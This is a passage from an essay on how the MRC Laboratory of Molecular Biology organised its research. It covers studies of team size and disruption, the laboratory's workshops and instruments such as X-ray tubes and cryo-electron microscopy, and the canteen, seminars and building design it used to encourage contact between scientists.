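By the late 1980s Winter could copy antibody genes directly from human white blood cells, which opened a way to making fully human antibodies. He still needed a way to search enormous numbers of antibodies for the few that would bind a given target. The Scripps Research Institute and the biotechnology company Stratagene seemed to be working together on the same idea, and Winter realised that with his resources he would be "outgunned".

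The MRC could not offer Winter more at the time, and established companies thought the idea too speculative, so in 1989 he helped found Cambridge Antibody Technology with a loan from an Australian firm. The MRC licensed its patents to the company in exchange for shares and a royalty. The company also paid for a scientist, John McCafferty, to work in Winter's group at the LMB.

McCafferty found that a virus that infects bacteria could carry antibody fragments on its surface. When he exposed a mixture of these viruses to the target and kept the ones that stuck, the right antibodies became up to a thousand times more common with each round. Later in 1990 the MRC gave Winter more space and posts in a new centre next door. The company's work with a pharmaceutical firm led to Humira.

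According to Winter, the LMB had "limited space, resources or appetite" for turning discoveries into products, and he had to "privatise" that part of his work. John Sulston, who had worked on Brenner's worm, left in the early 1990s to head the Sanger Centre, a new institute outside Cambridge, because sequencing whole genomes needed far more staff than an LMB group had. The laboratory stayed a collection of small groups partly because work that outgrew them could move elsewhere.

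Physics Today praises the LMB's egalitarianism but makes an exception for large projects, such as a giant neutrino detector or a space probe, which need firm management of people and schedules. The LMB avoided this difficulty by choosing problems that a few people could make progress on.

### Do small teams do more original work?

The best-known evidence that small is better comes from a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014, by Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They measured originality with the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three kinds:

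- F is the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- R is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper.

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R). It runs from 1, for a paper that later work cites without citing any of its sources, to −1, for a paper that later work always cites alongside its sources. If F is 6, B is 4 and R is 10, the score is 2/20, or 0.1.

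An earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), used somewhat less data. It reported that the disruption of papers fell by 70 per cent as teams grew from one author to fifty. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the most-cited 5 per cent, but 72 per cent more likely to write one among the most disruptive 5 per cent. Part of the effect arose because different people do different kinds of science, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in larger and smaller teams.

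Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from leading government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams, a result that deserves more attention from admirers of the LMB. The explanation might be that reviewers are cautious, that applicants write safe proposals, or that scientists feel bound by a plan once it has won money. Core funding should reduce the last two problems, but the comparison did not test whether it does.

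In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, "largely disconnected" efforts. The LMB's groups are also small, but the laboratory deliberately connects them.

The index has since been criticized because a longer reference list can lower a paper's score. Suppose the paper in the example had listed more references. One of the six papers that cited it alone might then also cite something on its list, making F and B both 5, and R might rise from 10 to 30. The score would fall from 0.1 to zero although the paper had exactly the same influence. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, which could make large teams look less disruptive than they are. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that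 the team-size effect was very small and became positive at eight or more authors.

In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied that a related analysis by the same critics had counted citations for only five years. They reproduced the critics' positive result, then showed that the small-team advantage returned when they counted citations for ten years or more. They argued that readers take longer to discover papers by small teams. In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann (2025) tried to settle the matter by running a set of equally defensible analyses instead of picking one. They found a small-team advantage, but it was so slight that its practical relevance seemed questionable.

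The newest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), reverses the finding using 47 million papers. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Larger teams now scored as more disruptive whether Huang and Xie counted citations for two years or thirty, so the five-year window cannot explain this result. The paper also proposes a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. This measure ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the old index. It also shows disruption rising with team size.

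Huang and Xie caution that they have not shown that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive. Heavily cited papers also tend to score well on their measure, because the papers citing them outnumber those that cite only the older work. Prize-winning papers are usually heavily cited and large teams attract more citations, so the measure may partly reflect fame. After seven years of argument, the effect of team size looks small at most, and even its direction depends on how it is measured, so it is a weak reason for keeping research groups small.

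### Group size in British biology

All of these studies count a paper's authors, who are not necessarily one research group. A leader with five staff may publish one paper with a student and the next with thirty collaborators in four countries. Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied groups directly in *Research groups: How big should they be?* (2015). The papers in their sample had 9.3 authors on average, more than the average number of people in a group.

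A survey emailed to 2,849 biologists who led groups in British universities got usable answers from 398, or about one in seven. The average group had 7.3 people including the leader, and the largest had 31. Counted the same way, a typical LMB group today has between five and nine, so typical group size cannot be what sets the LMB apart from British universities. The difference might be that the LMB has no very large groups. Some later institutes, such as Janelia in the United States, have formally limited group size.

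Cook and colleagues then counted each group's papers over the previous five years. A group twice as large published only about 48 per cent more papers, with about 9 per cent more citations per paper. Group size explained under a fifth of the variation in the number of papers and almost none of the variation in citations.

A straight line fitted the data well, with about ten papers over the five years for the leader and about two for each additional member, however many there already were. Larger groups had fewer papers per head because the leader's ten were averaged over more people. The data did not support the obvious explanation that large groups become inefficient. On that line, a single group of twelve would publish about 31 papers in five years, and two groups of six about 39 between them.

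This favours more leaders with fewer staff each, unless leaders cost more than about five times as much as the people they employ. It also fits the LMB's practice of keeping senior scientists at the bench. However, the survey is modest evidence because few people answered, and they may not be typical. Successful leaders also attract staff, so publishing more papers may lead to a larger group, as well as the reverse. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that appointing more leaders would probably lower their average quality, since a laboratory would have to go further down its list of candidates.

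## Workshops and shared instruments

A group of six people cannot build an X-ray generator, and groups at the LMB have never needed to. For the 1962 building, Perutz and his colleagues ordered large mechanical and electronic workshops, "as if it were a physics lab". They had spent years in a physics department, where people expected to build their own apparatus, and one home-built machine had already put them ahead of everyone else in their field.

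### Tony Broad's spinning anode

Soon after the MRC founded the unit in 1947, Perutz and Kendrew asked the council for money to hire an engineer, D. A. G. (Tony) Broad, to design a better X-ray tube. This was a large request for a unit whose founding grant, according to Strandberg, Dickerson and Rossmann (2009) in *50 Years of Protein Structure Analysis*, was £2,550 a year and had to support the two men and two research assistants.

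An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, the anode, inside a vacuum. The electrons give off X-rays as they stop, but nearly all their energy turns into heat. A stronger electron beam therefore produces more X-rays, but too strong a beam melts the anode. For a stationary anode, *Collecting data in the home laboratory* puts the limit at about one watt per micrometre of the electron beam's diameter. These tubes worked well for crystals of small molecules but were often too weak for protein crystals.

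Broad's rotating copper anode was 4.5 inches (11 centimetres) across. The electrons struck each patch of copper only briefly, and the patch cooled for the rest of the turn, so the anode could take a much stronger electron beam. According to Perutz, the tube's X-ray beam was ten times stronger than that of any commercial tube.

Huxley and Holmes (1997), in *Development of Synchrotron Radiation as a High-Intensity Source for X-ray Diffraction*, trace Broad's tube to an earlier design by a researcher named Taylor at the Royal Institution in London, which Broad improved. Uli Arndt, a crystallographer who later joined the LMB, developed another version of Taylor's tube in 1951, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Ulrich Wolfgang Arndt Crystallographic Apparatus 1948-1998*. In his Nobel lecture, *X-ray analysis of haemoglobin*, Perutz (1962) thanked L. G. Hayward for making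 the tubes and Michael Fuller for maintaining them.

### What ten times more X-rays made possible

A crystal of a large molecule contains fewer molecules than a crystal of the same size made from a small one, so its diffraction spots are fainter. The spots farthest from the centre of the pattern, which carry the finest detail, are the faintest. Faint spots need long exposures, and a beam with a tenth of the X-rays makes each exposure ten times as long.

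The number of spots also rises steeply with the detail required. Crystallographers describe detail by resolution, roughly the smallest distance at which two things still look separate, and measure it in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. Halving that distance multiplies the number of spots by eight, because the spots fill a sphere whose radius doubles. Kendrew (1962), in *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, described how he climbed this slope in three stages:

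| Resolution | Different spots needed | Stage completed | What the map could separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Å | 400 | 1957 | Protein chains |
| 2 Å | Nearly 10,000 | 1959 | Groups of atoms |
| 1.4 Å | About 25,000 | Unfinished in December 1962 | Individual atoms, just |

Kendrew had to measure most of the spots many times. To recover the phases, he needed the same spots from several crystals with heavy atoms in different places, and also exposures of different lengths. For the 2 Å map his team made about 250,000 measurements, or some 26 for each spot in the pattern. The measurements had to be accurate because the phases came from small differences between the crystals' spots, and the team kept the average error to between 2 and 4 per cent. X-rays also damage protein crystals, and Kendrew found that this made photographic methods increasingly hard to use at higher resolutions.

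A set of photographs that took four months with Broad's tube would have taken more than three years with an ordinary one. The stronger beam did not reduce damage to the crystals, which depends mainly on how much radiation they absorb, but it greatly reduced the time lost to mistakes. Kendrew had no theory for predicting which heavy-atom compounds would attach to myoglobin in the right way, so he tried several hundred, checking the X-ray pattern for changes, before he found two or three that worked. Speed probably mattered most in this search, because nearly every attempt failed.

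Kendrew also needed a computer. The 2 Å map took about twelve hours to compute on EDSAC II, which belonged to the university's Mathematical Laboratory, and Perutz estimated that this took around five billion additions and subtractions. Kendrew believed that his team were the first crystallographers to use an electronic computer. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* dates the first such calculations to 1952 and 1953, for inorganic crystals, but also gives myoglobin as the first protein. For the last stage Kendrew used an automatic diffractometer, which measures each spot with a counter instead of film. Arndt had designed it with David Phillips of the Royal Institution. After measuring a quarter of a million spots from film, Kendrew said, "I would not care to have to undertake such a task a second time".

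The Nobel Prize Museum's *X-ray crystallography camera* says that this equipment contributed decisively to the first protein structures. Perutz gave the museum the camera, and the museum's text closely follows his account, so the two are probably not independent. Kendrew's figures are better evidence because they show how much measurement the method required. But the structures also depended on the idea of using heavy atoms and on the chemistry Vernon Ingram used to attach them to haemoglobin.

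Researchers at King's College London did the X-ray work behind the double helix with a tube made by Birkbeck College, according to the Science Museum Group's *X-ray microfocus tube used by King's College Team*. Broad's tube played no part in the discovery.

### The building of 1962

Perutz wanted everyone in the new laboratory to have the kind of help that Broad had given him and Kendrew. Besides the mechanical and electronic workshops, the building had a photographic workshop, which mattered because scientists then recorded most of their data on film. Central stores kept routine chemicals and supplies, and a service engineer kept the instruments running, so nobody had to wait for a delivery or for a manufacturer to send someone. Scientists shared instruments, which saved money and made people talk to each other.

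Each of these arrangements removed a delay, and Perutz claimed that people at the LMB could work faster than anywhere else he knew. He had no figures to support this, but the logic is sound for experimental work, because when an experiment usually fails, the number of attempts a scientist can make in a year matters a great deal.

The workshops also let scientists change their instruments as their questions changed. To study how muscle contracts, Hugh Huxley and Kenneth Holmes needed X-ray pictures of living muscle, which is up to 80 per cent water and scatters X-rays weakly. In the early 1960s Holmes and a colleague fitted a French electron gun to one of Broad's tubes and raised the power per unit area of the anode tenfold. He and Huxley then added a bent mirror and a curved crystal to collect and focus the rays. This let them record in about 15 minutes patterns that had taken hours or days.

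This was still too slow to follow a contraction. To get one average picture, they made a frog muscle contract for a second 900 times, with two minutes between contractions, which took thirty hours. They needed an even stronger beam, which was hard to get from a spinning anode. The electron stream an anode can withstand rises only with the square root of its surface speed, while the stress pulling it apart rises with the square of the speed. Doubling the X-rays therefore means moving the surface four times as fast, which makes the stress sixteen times as great.

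They tried anyway, with an anode like a bicycle wheel, 24 inches across. If it turned as fast as Broad's, its surface would move about 5.3 times as quickly, allowing about 2.3 times the X-rays but with 28 times the stress. They ran it inside an old centrifuge casing to contain it if it exploded. Huxley and Holmes called it "a terrifying device to operate" and concluded that large gains would have to come from elsewhere.

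The next large gain came from a synchrotron, a ring in which accelerated electrons give off X-rays as magnets bend their path. In September 1970, after moving to Heidelberg, Holmes and two colleagues tried the one in Hamburg. Their crude first set-up gave a pattern ten times stronger than the best laboratory source could. No workshop could build a synchrotron, and Huxley used this to argue for founding a European laboratory, which became EMBL.

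LMB scientists came to use synchrotrons run by other institutions. In 1994 they solved the structure of F1-ATPase, part of the machinery that cells use to make energy, and John Walker shared a Nobel prize for his work on it. They used X-rays from the national synchrotron at Daresbury, in the north of England, according to *50th anniversary of the Stanford SSRL synchrotron radiation and protein crystallography initiative*.

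### Microscopes, circuit boards and software

The mechanical and electronic workshops began with X-ray equipment and now build for every division. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Workshops* lists a robot for genomics, cameras that follow animals by their body heat, and a blade for cutting ultra-thin slices of brain. A recent project in the laboratory's *Mechanical Workshop* lets a light microscope photograph a living cell in eight colours at once. The laboratory's *Electronics Workshop* is open to everyone from doctoral students to group leaders. Its staff help turn rough ideas into finished instruments and can make a complex circuit board within hours.

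Some instruments later became commercial products. Several manufacturers licensed Arndt's instruments, including the automatic diffractometer, a camera for crystals with very large molecules and a television-style X-ray detector. In the 1980s John White, who had helped trace the worm's nerve cells, wanted to see individual cells in worm embryos. He worked with Brad Amos and others on a confocal microscope, which blocks out-of-focus light to give a sharp picture of one thin layer inside a cell. The American company Bio-Rad sold the instrument, and confocal microscopes are now standard equipment in biology.

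LMB scientists wrote much of their own software for similar reasons. When Sanger's group learned to read DNA in short stretches, Rodger Staden wrote programs to find where they overlapped and join them into one sequence. Andrew Leslie developed MOSFLM, which turns X-ray images into a list of spot strengths. It works on data from the rotation method, in which the crystal turns slightly during each exposure. Arndt and Alan Wonacott developed that method at the LMB, and *X-ray data processing* says it has underpinned the use of X-rays to solve biological structures. Outside laboratories also adopted these programs.

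The Executive Committee's preference for requests that overlap also affects which instruments the laboratory buys. If one group wants a microscope for worms and another wants one for cultured cells, they have a better chance of getting a single instrument that can do both. IfM reports that using shared equipment also benefits research by leading scientists to new questions, which in turn require new technology, a process that took forty-five years in the LMB's best example.

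### Richard Henderson and the electron microscope

Richard Henderson, who later directed the LMB, wanted to know the structure of bacteriorhodopsin, a protein that sits in a cell membrane. Nobody could then grow the thick crystals of it that X-ray work requires, but in the membrane the molecules naturally form a crystal one molecule thick.

An electron microscope can use a crystal that thin because electrons interact with matter far more strongly than X-rays do. Magnetic lenses can also focus electrons into an image, which contains the phases that X-ray film does not record. But electrons quickly destroy proteins, and the vacuum inside the microscope dries them out.

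Henderson and Nigel Unwin, also at the LMB, kept the membrane from drying out by embedding it in glucose. They used so few electrons that a single molecule was barely visible, so they had a computer average images of thousands of identical ones. They tilted the specimen to view it from different angles, then combined the views into a three-dimensional model using a method that David DeRosier and Aaron Klug of the LMB had published in 1968. The model in Henderson and Unwin's 1975 paper, *Three-dimensional model of purple membrane obtained by electron microscopy*, had a resolution of 7 Å and showed seven rods crossing the membrane.

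Locating the atoms took another fifteen years. Henderson had to cool the specimens to slow the damage, correct for small distortions in the crystals and find steadier microscopes, some of which belonged to other laboratories. He published the atomic model in 1990, at a resolution of about 3.5 Å, with co-authors who included microscopists in Berlin and Berkeley.

Most proteins do not form flat crystals, so Henderson next asked whether the microscope could work without crystals. In 1995 he calculated that about 10,000 pictures of separate copies of a molecule would contain enough information to locate its atoms, provided the molecule was above a certain size. Real pictures contained much less information because the electrons made the frozen molecules move, which blurred the images. Digital cameras added more blur because they turned the electrons into light before recording them.

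Henderson, Wasi Faruqi and Greg McMullan spent years at the LMB developing a camera that could record electrons directly on a silicon chip. They worked with chip designers at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, a British national laboratory, and with the microscope manufacturer FEI. The new cameras were sharper and fast enough to take a short film instead of a single photograph, so a computer could track each molecule and remove the blur caused by its movement.

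Sjors Scheres, another LMB group leader, wrote the software, a program called RELION that was released in 2012. It starts with a rough three-dimensional model and thousands of noisy pictures. It compares each picture with the model seen from many directions and calculates how probable each direction is. It then builds a new model, giving the likelier directions more weight, and repeats the process until the model stops changing.

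In 2013 Scheres, McMullan and two colleagues used the new camera and this software to obtain ribosome structures at about 4 Å from some 30,000 pictures, nearly a hundred times fewer than earlier work had needed. In 2020 an LMB team and the microscope's manufacturer imaged the iron-storing protein apoferritin at 1.22 Å, enough to see separate atoms. Apoferritin is close to a best case because it is unusually rigid and symmetrical.

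The workshops' contribution is clearest in specimen preparation. Before imaging, scientists plunge a thin film of protein solution into a very cold liquid, so fast that the water turns to glass instead of ice. Steve Scotcher, who headed the mechanical workshop, co-authored a paper with the physicist Chris Russo on a device that keeps the coolant at a steady temperature. The workshop also built Russo a machine that treats graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, to make it a more reliable support for the protein.

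Henderson shared the 2017 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two people who had developed essential steps elsewhere. Jacques Dubochet had worked out the rapid freezing at EMBL in Heidelberg, and Joachim Frank, working in New York State, had developed ways of combining pictures of single molecules. The LMB's particular contribution was to keep people working on the protein, the camera and the software in one building for decades, so that the person who needed a better camera could help design it.

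### How many prizes did the tools win?

Judging by the official citations, six of the LMB's twelve Nobel prizes were for methods: DNA sequencing (1980), crystallographic electron microscopy (1982), monoclonal antibodies (1984), computer models of chemical reactions (2013), electron cryo-microscopy (2017) and the display of antibodies on viruses (2018). This is strong evidence that the LMB valued making tools, but weaker evidence that its workshops were important. Only the two electron microscopy prizes were for work with large physical instruments. The others depended mainly on chemistry, cell culture, genetics or computing, even if the workshops made some of the apparatus. Conversely, Perutz and Kendrew's prize for protein structures counts as a discovery, though their work depended heavily on Broad's tube.

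Separating the effect of the workshops from that of the scientists who used them would require comparing similar scientists with and without such help. The record of the LMB's rivals is a rough substitute, and the evidence is mixed. Pauling's group beat the better-equipped Cambridge team to the alpha helix, the coil that makes up most of myoglobin, through chemical knowledge and model-building. Dorothy Hodgkin, at Oxford, found the structures of penicillin and vitamin B12 without a laboratory like the LMB, though both molecules are far smaller than a protein. Her structure of insulin, a small protein, came only in 1969, a decade after Kendrew's 2 Å map. In 1965 the Royal Institution solved the enzyme lysozyme, the next protein after myoglobin and haemoglobin. It had also built its own instruments, so its success supports the case for workshops but shows that the LMB was not the only laboratory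 to have them.

The LMB's lead in equipment later shrank. Venki Ramakrishnan shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the ribosome with Thomas Steitz of Yale and Ada Yonath of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, and all three had used synchrotrons that were open to outside scientists. Late in 2013 a team in San Francisco used a rival American camera to determine the structure of a membrane protein at 3.4 Å without crystals. In 2020 a group in Göttingen imaged apoferritin at 1.25 Å resolution at almost the same time as the LMB. Home-built instruments seem to have given the LMB its clearest advantage in the 1950s, when hardly anyone else in the field had comparable ones.

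### Upkeep, queues and apprentices

Manufacturers eventually copy good instruments. Elliott Brothers, a British engineering firm, was selling Broad's tubes by the mid-1960s, and rotating-anode generators from other companies later became standard in structural biology laboratories. A workshop therefore gives its scientists a head start of perhaps ten years, and it has to keep inventing to stay ahead. Otherwise it spends its time on useful repairs that an outside firm could also do.

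The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology says that its mechanical workshop works much faster than an outside company and at a "dramatically reduced cost", but gives no figures. UK Research and Innovation's *Electronics Engineer* (2025) advertised a permanent post in the electronics workshop at £45,869 to £51,547 a year. Ten people on that scale would cost about half a million pounds before pensions and other overheads, somewhat less than the core funding for one average group. The electron microscopes cost far more and need a suitable building. Lab Manager's *Innovative Design Key to World-Renowned Facility’s Success* explains that the 2013 building has its heavy plant in separate towers and an energy centre, partly to keep vibration away from the laboratories.

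A less visible drawback of sharing is that scientists may have to wait for an instrument. Perutz does not mention queues, and with thirty scientists they may have been short. With several hundred, someone has to decide who goes first, and a project that needs an unusual setting for a week can hold up everyone else. Favouring requests that overlap also makes it harder to fund an instrument that only one group can see a use for, and Broad's tube began as a request from just two people.

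The laboratory depends most on a few skilled people who stay a long time. Scotcher retired after more than forty years at the LMB. His successor, Adam Fowle, joined the workshop as an apprentice straight from school in September 1993 and trained for four and a half years. He later left for the workshop of the university's clinical school and returned in 2011. The LMB still takes apprentices. Training one takes nearly as long as a full period of core funding, so a laboratory funded by three-year grants would run out of money before its apprentice qualified.

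## The canteen, the open doors and the yearly seminars

Scientists get little from a good workshop or a clever neighbour unless they know what each can do. Perutz believed that laboratories often fail because their scientists never talk to each other, and he planned the 1962 building so that they could hardly avoid it. He did not say which failures he had in mind, but one may have been his own. In 1950 he and two colleagues published wrong models of protein chains because they did not know a chemical fact that Pauling knew.

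### Gisela Perutz's canteen

The new laboratory had a canteen that opened for morning coffee, lunch and tea. Perutz's wife, Gisela, ran it, and took care that the food was good and that people made friends there. Perutz wrote that she did this for over twenty years, but the laboratory's archive photograph *Gisela Perutz Retirement* is dated "c. 1970s". Twenty years from 1962 would end in 1982, so one of the two is probably a few years out. The laboratory's *LMB 365* (2019) adds that the food was reasonably priced, and that some people credited the canteen with part of the laboratory's success.

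Perutz used the canteen to keep up with his staff. Even late in his life he would look for young scientists at lunch or tea and ask what they were working on, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology.

Perutz also removed the barriers he had disliked elsewhere. At the Cavendish, most people could reach the professor only through his secretary's office. Perutz's own office door opened straight onto the passage, so anyone could walk in. A foreign visitor once walked in and asked whether he could give Perutz a lecture. Perutz said not just now, but the visitor gave it anyway, from a set of cards.

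When money ran short during construction, Perutz suggested leaving the locks off all the doors to cut the bill and symbolise the absence of secrets. The missing locks may have shown newcomers how the founders expected them to behave, though they are unlikely to have changed what people told one another.

The canteen suited a small laboratory. In 1962 the laboratory had about sixty scientists, students and visitors, and anyone who came to tea regularly could soon have met them all. The present building houses about 450 scientists, too many for anyone to meet over coffee.

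### Crick Week

Most laboratories hold seminars, but Perutz noticed that often only the speaker's own group came. Crick therefore started an annual week of talks for the whole laboratory, which people called Crick Week. He dominated it with searching questions and sharp comments until he left for the Salk Institute in California.

The laboratory still meets for a week of talks each October, now called the Lab Symposium. This is very probably the successor to Crick Week, since the format and purpose are the same, although the laboratory's *LMB prizes recognise exceptional achievements* (2026) does not mention Crick. The symposium ends with prizes for doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and support staff. The staff prize is named after Eileen Southgate, who helped to trace the worm's nerve cells.

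A compulsory week of seminars brings together people who would never choose to sit together in the canteen, but it works only if the institute is small enough. If each of the 54 groups gave one talk, there would be about eleven talks a day for five days. An institute of 200 groups would have to run parallel sessions, and its scientists would go back to hearing about their own field.

### Corridors in the 2013 building

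By the end of its life the 1962 building was very crowded. When Connor visited in 2002, freezers and centrifuges lined the corridors and the laboratories were messy and overfull. The crowding must have led to some of the talk for which the LMB was famous, because people had no room to avoid each other.

Pelham and his colleagues tried to keep this effect in a building twice as large by giving each corridor the same density of scientists as in the first LMB building. Löwe told Lab Manager that in many large new research buildings the staff are too spread out, so talking to someone becomes an effort and the place seems to lack energy.

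The planners started with the benches and worked outwards. Desks for writing up results stand close to the benches, and group leaders' offices are among the desks. The shared equipment is across the corridor, so scientists may run into someone on their way to a machine. Partial walls between the laboratories let neighbouring groups share equipment and let a group grow or shrink. Two long laboratory blocks face each other across an atrium, which people can cross at four points on every floor. Windows into the laboratories and equipment rooms make colleagues easy to find. The restaurant is on the roof, as it was in the old building.

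The larger building copies the density of the old one, so a scientist will run into about as many people as before, but they will be a smaller share of the laboratory. The atrium, the restaurant and the October symposium have to provide contact with the rest.

Löwe says that some of the LMB's most successful scientists spend so much time talking in the restaurant that outsiders would be alarmed. That fits Perutz's theory, but the success could also have come first, since scientists with permanent posts and good records are freer to take long lunches.

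### Sanger takes up DNA

According to the theory, two people meet by chance and each learns what the other knows and can do. One then helps the other or criticises the work, which leads to a new project or a better version of the old one.

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) traces an example from outside the LMB step by step. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny describe their computer models of chromosomes at a conference. He realised that his laboratory in Edinburgh had experimental methods that could improve the models, and he spoke to Dekker and Mirny afterwards. The three laboratories published the result in *Science* in 2018.

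The LMB's best example is Frederick Sanger's move from proteins to DNA. Sanger remembered a lot of pressure to take up DNA, particularly from Crick, who "was always around the lab talking to people about DNA", and said he found this useful. In the laboratory's *1980 Chemistry Prize* he says that with people like Crick around, it was hard to ignore nucleic acids. He later invented the sequencing method that won him his second Nobel prize.

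Sanger began working on nucleic acids before he and Crick shared a building or a canteen. The historian Lara Marks writes that he had started experiments on them by the late 1950s, partly because of discussions with Crick. At that time Sanger worked in the university's biochemistry department and Crick in the hut outside the Cavendish. Sharing a building after 1962 probably made it harder for Sanger to drop the subject.

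Milstein's move into immunology and Winter's switch to antibodies also began with a colleague's suggestion, but in both cases the colleague was a senior scientist, and Winter got his suggestion while the laboratory was considering him for tenure. Advice from a senior colleague is easier to take than a remark from a stranger in the lunch queue. Some conversations must also have led to unproductive research, but people have less reason to record those.

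### "Intimidating intellectuals"

Pelham wrote that a chat over coffee or the response to an internal seminar could influence a scientist as strongly as an order from above. He called the senior people he met as a young group leader "intimidating intellectuals", and said they were very accessible and took an alarmingly close interest in his work.

He meant this as praise. In 2002, as deputy director, he told Connor that the laboratory wanted plenty of people who would challenge a colleague's thinking. He thought that large groups tend to follow one line of thought and neglect the alternatives, and that an awkward neighbour can correct this. He described the result as debate rather than competition.

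Perutz thought it a sad day when Crick and his sharp comments left for California, but a second-year student who had to present a failed experiment to Crick might have felt differently. The best-known descriptions of the culture come from Perutz, Pelham and Löwe, who all rose to run the laboratory. People put off by the culture had less reason to write about it, and some of them presumably left. Nobody can therefore say how many good scientists the LMB lost this way, or whether those who stayed did better work because they had to defend it.

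### Asbestos in Paris

The value of a chance meeting is hard to measure because people choose their neighbours. Two laboratories may ask for adjoining space because they already work together. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines a case in which people had little choice of neighbours.

In 1996 the French government banned asbestos from public buildings. Jussieu, a large science campus in Paris, was full of it. From 1997 a separate public body cleared the site section by section, in five waves of moves over seventeen years. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went. As a result, 383 pairs of laboratories that had been in different buildings ended up in the same one, and 248 pairs that had shared a building were separated.

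Catalini tracked nearly 40,000 papers published by the campus from 1980 to 2010. He compared each pair's joint papers before and after a move, using the other pairs to allow for general changes over the years. Pairs that came to share a building were 3.5 times more likely to publish together. They had not been collaborating more in the years just before the move, which suggests they had not lobbied to become neighbours.

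Joint papers were still rare. The average pair had a 0.4 per cent chance of publishing together in a given year, and sharing a building added about 1.5 percentage points. The increase took two years or more to appear. A visitor on a two-year fellowship would have left before most of the benefit arrived, so proximity may help more in a laboratory with many permanent staff.

The effect came mainly from pairs that had previously used different keywords and cited different papers. Laboratories in similar fields probably already knew about each other from conferences and journals. This pattern supports the early steps of the theory, where people meet and learn what others can do. Catalini did not observe any conversations, though. He had to infer what happened between laboratories from which buildings they were in and what they published.

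Sharing a building also changed the quality of joint work. Among pairs that collaborated, those in the same building were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter, but they also seem to have produced more papers in the least-cited quarter. Catalini's explanation is that working with a neighbour is easy, so neighbours take on weak ideas that would not justify a trip across the campus and put more effort into their good ones.

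Catalini found that separation did not significantly reduce collaboration, and this is the best evidence here on working at a distance. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, concludes from this study and others that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping one going. The LMB's history fits this conclusion, since Henderson finished his work on bacteriorhodopsin with help from microscopists abroad.

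Separated laboratories, however, cited fewer of the same papers as the years passed. Neighbours had evidently been telling each other about work they would not otherwise have read.

While laboratories were being moved around the campus, the share of work that crossed laboratory boundaries fell by about two percentage points. Collaboration with new neighbours rose, but collaboration with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more. Catalini suggests that the moves gave laboratories worse neighbours than they would have picked, and that scientists will keep doing what is easiest unless their incentives also change.

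### Ninety minutes at Harvard

A randomised experiment studied face-to-face meetings more directly. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School, which was offering $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging. Prospective applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012, and 402 people took part.

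Each evening the organisers assigned participants at random to one of four rooms. Everyone had a poster describing their idea. For 45 minutes half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information and differed only in whom they had been able to talk to.

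Of the pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28 per cent applied for a grant together, 75 per cent more than the 0.16 per cent of pairs who had been in different rooms on the same evening. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. Because these counts are small, the estimate is imprecise, and it is significant at the 5 or 10 per cent level depending on the statistical model. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the effect of sharing a room is about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

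The experiment tests whether a meeting leads to a joint proposal, under conditions that favoured one, because everyone had come looking for money for a new project. Some 400 people spent 90 minutes each to produce about eight extra partnerships, or roughly 75 hours of scientists' time for each one. Meeting in a canteen takes less extra time, because people have to eat lunch anyway.

The evening included 15 minutes when everyone mingled over refreshments in a common space. Yet attending the same evening had no significant effect on whether two people applied together, and neither did having neighbouring posters. One short break is a poor test of a canteen that people visit every day for years. Still, the session that worked at Harvard required everybody to explain their research to strangers, which is more like Crick Week than a coffee break.

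Lane and colleagues followed the same participants' publications for the next six years, so their study extends the Harvard experiment rather than confirming it independently. They also had data from electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face for at least a minute, although about a quarter of the badges failed. They measured learning with the subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers, counting those that one scientist had used before the event and the other took up only afterwards. This borrowing doubled among pairs whose interests overlapped moderately, but barely changed among pairs with very little or a great deal in common.

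Joint papers followed a similar pattern. Over the six years, a meeting between people with some common ground led to 1.2 more papers, and a meeting between people in the same field led to about one fewer. The gain is based on only about 300 pairs, the 1.9 per cent whose clinical fields partly overlapped.

Neighbouring laboratories in Paris gained most when their fields were far apart, whereas the early Harvard results were strongest for researchers in the same clinical area. This may be because the Harvard applicants had four weeks to write a proposal, which favours people who already understand each other, while the Paris laboratories had years to learn what a stranger could offer. Pelham wrote that the LMB tries to have groups with complementary but related interests, and the six-year results suggest that this is about the right distance between fields.

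### Coffee without a shared budget

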